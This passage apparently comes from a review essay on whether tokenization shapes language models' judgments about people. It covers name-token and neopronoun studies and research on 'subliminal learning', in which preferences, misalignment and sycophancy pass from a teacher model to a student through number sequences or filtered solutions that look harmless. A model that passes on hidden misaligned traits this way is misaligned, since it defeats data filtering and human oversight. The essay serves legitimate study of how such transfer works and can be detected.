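In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tried to remove this confound. They made 200 pairs of first names from Florida's voter records, with the names in each pair similar in frequency, length, and associated race and gender. One name in each pair was a single token in all three of their main models, and the other took two or three tokens.

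Each prompt gave a short file on an applicant or a patient and ended with "In one adjective," the name, and "seems". The researchers then measured the probabilities of adjectives that fit a concept, such as competence, and of adjectives that oppose it. They combined these into a score:

S = Σ P(a) w(a)

Here P(a) is the probability of adjective a and w(a) is its weight. For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of 5 and "lacking" a weight of −3.13. For a patient, the concept being scored is cause for concern, so "worried" has a positive weight. They computed the score at a middle layer, as the logit lens does, and again at the output. The table gives the single-token name's score minus the split name's score, averaged over the three models.

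| Concept | Middle layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a fellowship applicant | 0.131 | −0.027 (could be zero) |
| Competence of a job applicant | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Concern about a patient | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Trustworthiness of a borrower | 0.051 | 0.081 |

The middle-layer averages come almost entirely from Qwen3-4B. Its gap for fellowship applicants was 0.366, compared with 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 for Ministral-3-3B. The output scores are more relevant to judgments because they reflect which adjective the model would write, and two of the four gaps are reversed there. In a wider test, seven of eight models gave the split name the higher competence score at the output, so splitting a name doesn't simply put it at a disadvantage.

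Nayeem and Rafiei also pushed the hidden states of two paired names in opposite directions along an axis such as competence. In each model, the later choice between the two people shifted as expected in at least 195 of 200 pairs. This is good evidence that the choice depends on that axis. But the researchers chose the size of the push, so the experiment doesn't show that the ordinary difference between two names is large enough to change a choice.

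They acknowledge that they don't know how often each name appeared in the models' training text. If two names are equally common among Florida voters but only one has its own token, that name is probably more common in text. Matching names on voter records can therefore leave much of the confound in place.

A cleaner test would tokenize the same name in two ways, such as "Emily" as one token and as "Em" plus "ily", so that fame, frequency and associated gender would be identical. Researchers could borrow their measurements from *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which measures how far a hidden state extends along a persona vector, how strongly the response expresses the trait, and what the model chooses, such as how much money to share. If the model correctly recognized the name under both tokenizations but chose differently, that would be direct evidence of an altered judgment.

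### Pronouns in fragments

A study of pronouns better isolates the effect of tokens. Some people use neopronouns such as "xe" and "xem" instead of "she" and "her". Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Tokenization Matters* that tokenizers keep "her" whole but split "xem" into "x" and "em". They gave Pythia models sentences that stated a person's pronouns and then left a blank for one of them. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose a form of the right pronoun 97% of the time for "he", 72% for "she" and less than 1% for "xe". Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did no better on "xe".

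The researchers then replaced a tenth of the pronouns in Wikipedia biographies with forms of "xe" and fine-tuned the smallest model on the edited text. In one version they kept the original tokens, and in the other they gave each form its own token. They also tried training only the model's token embeddings. The table shows how often the model used "xe" correctly after fine-tuning.

| Part of the model trained | Original tokens | One token for each form |
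|---|---|---|
| Everything | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| Token embeddings only | 16.8% | 53.6% |

Both versions used the same biographies and the same starting model, so word frequency can't explain the difference between the columns. For the 53.6% result, the layers above the embeddings hadn't changed, so they must already have been able to use an unfamiliar pronoun once it reached them in a suitable form. Part of the gain may come from the output, though, because the test depends on the probabilities of the pronouns, and Lesci and colleagues found that small models give a string much more probability when it has its own token.

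Before fine-tuning, the models often preferred ungrammatical sentences with a word such as "the" or "those" before the neopronoun. This suggests that they didn't recognize it as a pronoun, which is closer to misreading the word than to judging the person differently. The misgendered person is no better off in either case, but the remedy is different. Consistent with this interpretation, *MISGENDERED* (2023) found that models also improved moderately when the prompt included a few examples of neopronouns in use. The token experiment needs to be repeated on current models, which are far larger and have probably seen more neopronouns in training.

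### Preferences passed on through numbers

Fine-tuning a model on text that seems unrelated to a preference can still change that preference. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any output that didn't match a strict format, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then showed a much stronger preference for owls, although the numbers never mentioned them. A student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, even though the researchers had kept only correct and harmless-looking solutions.

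Subliminal learning generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, so the numbers don't contain a signal that every model can learn. Cloud and colleagues helped explain the effect by proving that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

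This effect comes from further training rather than detokenization, since the way the text is split doesn't change and the early layers have no unusual fragments to join. It is relevant here only because, if what happens in early layers can change a preference, those layers aren't irrelevant to preferences simply by coming first.

### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

One explanation of subliminal learning does involve tokens. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) point out that a model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions in its residual stream, so the output matrix can't give every token a direction perpendicular to all the others. As a result, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". They call these tokens entangled. On their account, the teacher writes "087" slightly more often,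 and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

Zur and colleagues tested part of this explanation without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven. But the explanation seemed incomplete. Entangled tokens usually have low probabilities, so they prevented a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano from writing improbable tokens. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, which was still substantial.

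Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect doesn't require entanglement. They traced it to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. These made up about 5–18% of the data. A student trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while one trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it. Fine-tuning a single early layer was also enough to transfer the preference. They describe the effect as fragile because even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

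Divergence tokens show which parts of the data matter, but not how learning to write one number instead of another changes a preference for animals.

### Steering vectors and the output matrix

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a mechanism. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's hidden states on average:

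v = average of [h(instruction + prompt) − h(neutral instruction + prompt)]

After fine-tuning, the student's hidden states had shifted in a similar direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's hidden states while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. When they reset the student's hidden states along the direction it had learned, more than half of the preference disappeared. The account also predicts which preferences transfer. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector steered the original model, the more of that preference the student acquired (correlation 0.75).

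Under this account, the numbers carry faint traces of a direction that has one meaning in that model. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, found that a student that learned from the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. A student that learned only from the numbers the teacher wrote did much worse, even with tens of thousands of sequences. They conclude that the large datasets in ordinary subliminal learning mainly average out noise.

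The output matrix still matters for some preferences. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed the name of a brand or other entity from what the student was trained to predict, but the student's probability of writing it still rose to 0.40 on average. Editing the output matrix so that this token no longer resembled its neighbours almost eliminated the effect, while random edits of the same size didn't. Sycophancy, which is a general way of behaving rather than a preference for a single word, passed mainly through the rest of the network.

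Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested how well entanglement explains the effect of the number prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between a number's and an animal's vectors in the output matrix correlated at 0.19 with the prompt's effect. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation was only 0.11. For subliminal learning itself, Velmurugan compared several measures with published results for 16 animals. The steering-based measure correlated at 0.77 with those results. The similarity of output vectors correlated at 0.56, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

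Velmurugan's work also shows how token counts can produce a false result. Qwen3 splits numbers into several tokens, and averaging the scores per token gave a positive association between numbers and animals in the 1.7-billion-parameter model (0.23). The association came entirely from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers, and controlling for length reduced it to −0.03. Studies of names face a similar problem when names with different numbers of tokens also differ in other ways.

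### What a change in early layers can do

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) supports the result that training one early layer is enough. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additions to its weights while the weights themselves stay fixed. The prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was Qwen. When Nief and colleagues switched on the additions only in the MLPs of the first half of the layers, and only at the tokens for the name "Qwen", they recovered most of the effect. Switching them on everywhere else left little of it. A change in early layers, at a word unrelated to animals, was therefore enough to alter which animal the model preferred.

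A defender of the peripheral view can reply, probably correctly, that early layers only start the process and the preference itself arises later. Nief and colleagues copied the MLP outputs from these early layers into a model without the preference. This reproduced the preference from many positions in the prompt, but not from the last position before the answer, which implies that attention must process the signal further. Velmurugan found something similar by copying the hidden state at the answer position from one number prompt to another. On a scale where 1 is full control, the copied state's influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 halfway through the model and 0.59 three-quarters of the way through. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was already 0.77 at the halfway point. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* traced a learned preference for certain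 answer letters in Qwen2.5-7B to a direction in late layers.

But the reply doesn't rescue the premise, because later layers are protected only if differences in tokenization never reach the directions they use.

Subliminal learning doesn't show that an unusual split reaches those directions, because it involves changed weights, while a token quirk can occur in a model whose weights are fixed. It is also less robust than the first reports suggested. In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt it had seen in training, but only 20% under a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The original model named them 9% of the time. Transfer has been more consistent in OpenAI's models, but the company doesn't publish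 how its fine-tuning service works.

### The fifth premise

The fifth premise doesn't follow from the other four, since a trace of the tokens could still affect a choice directly. It could be true anyway, but nobody has shown that it is. None of the studies isolates an altered judgment, either. Familiarity might explain the differences in the name studies, the pronoun study mostly finds a failure to recognize words, and the similarity ratings of Chinese characters could reflect either misreadings or altered concepts.

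Token effects are probably small when a word is common and one option is clearly better. But in close decisions about people, any effect would affect some people more than others. Nayeem and Rafiei checked whether each of 7,469 fairly common first names was a single token in at least one of twelve tokenizers. This was true of 65% of the names associated with white men and 12% of those associated with Black women.
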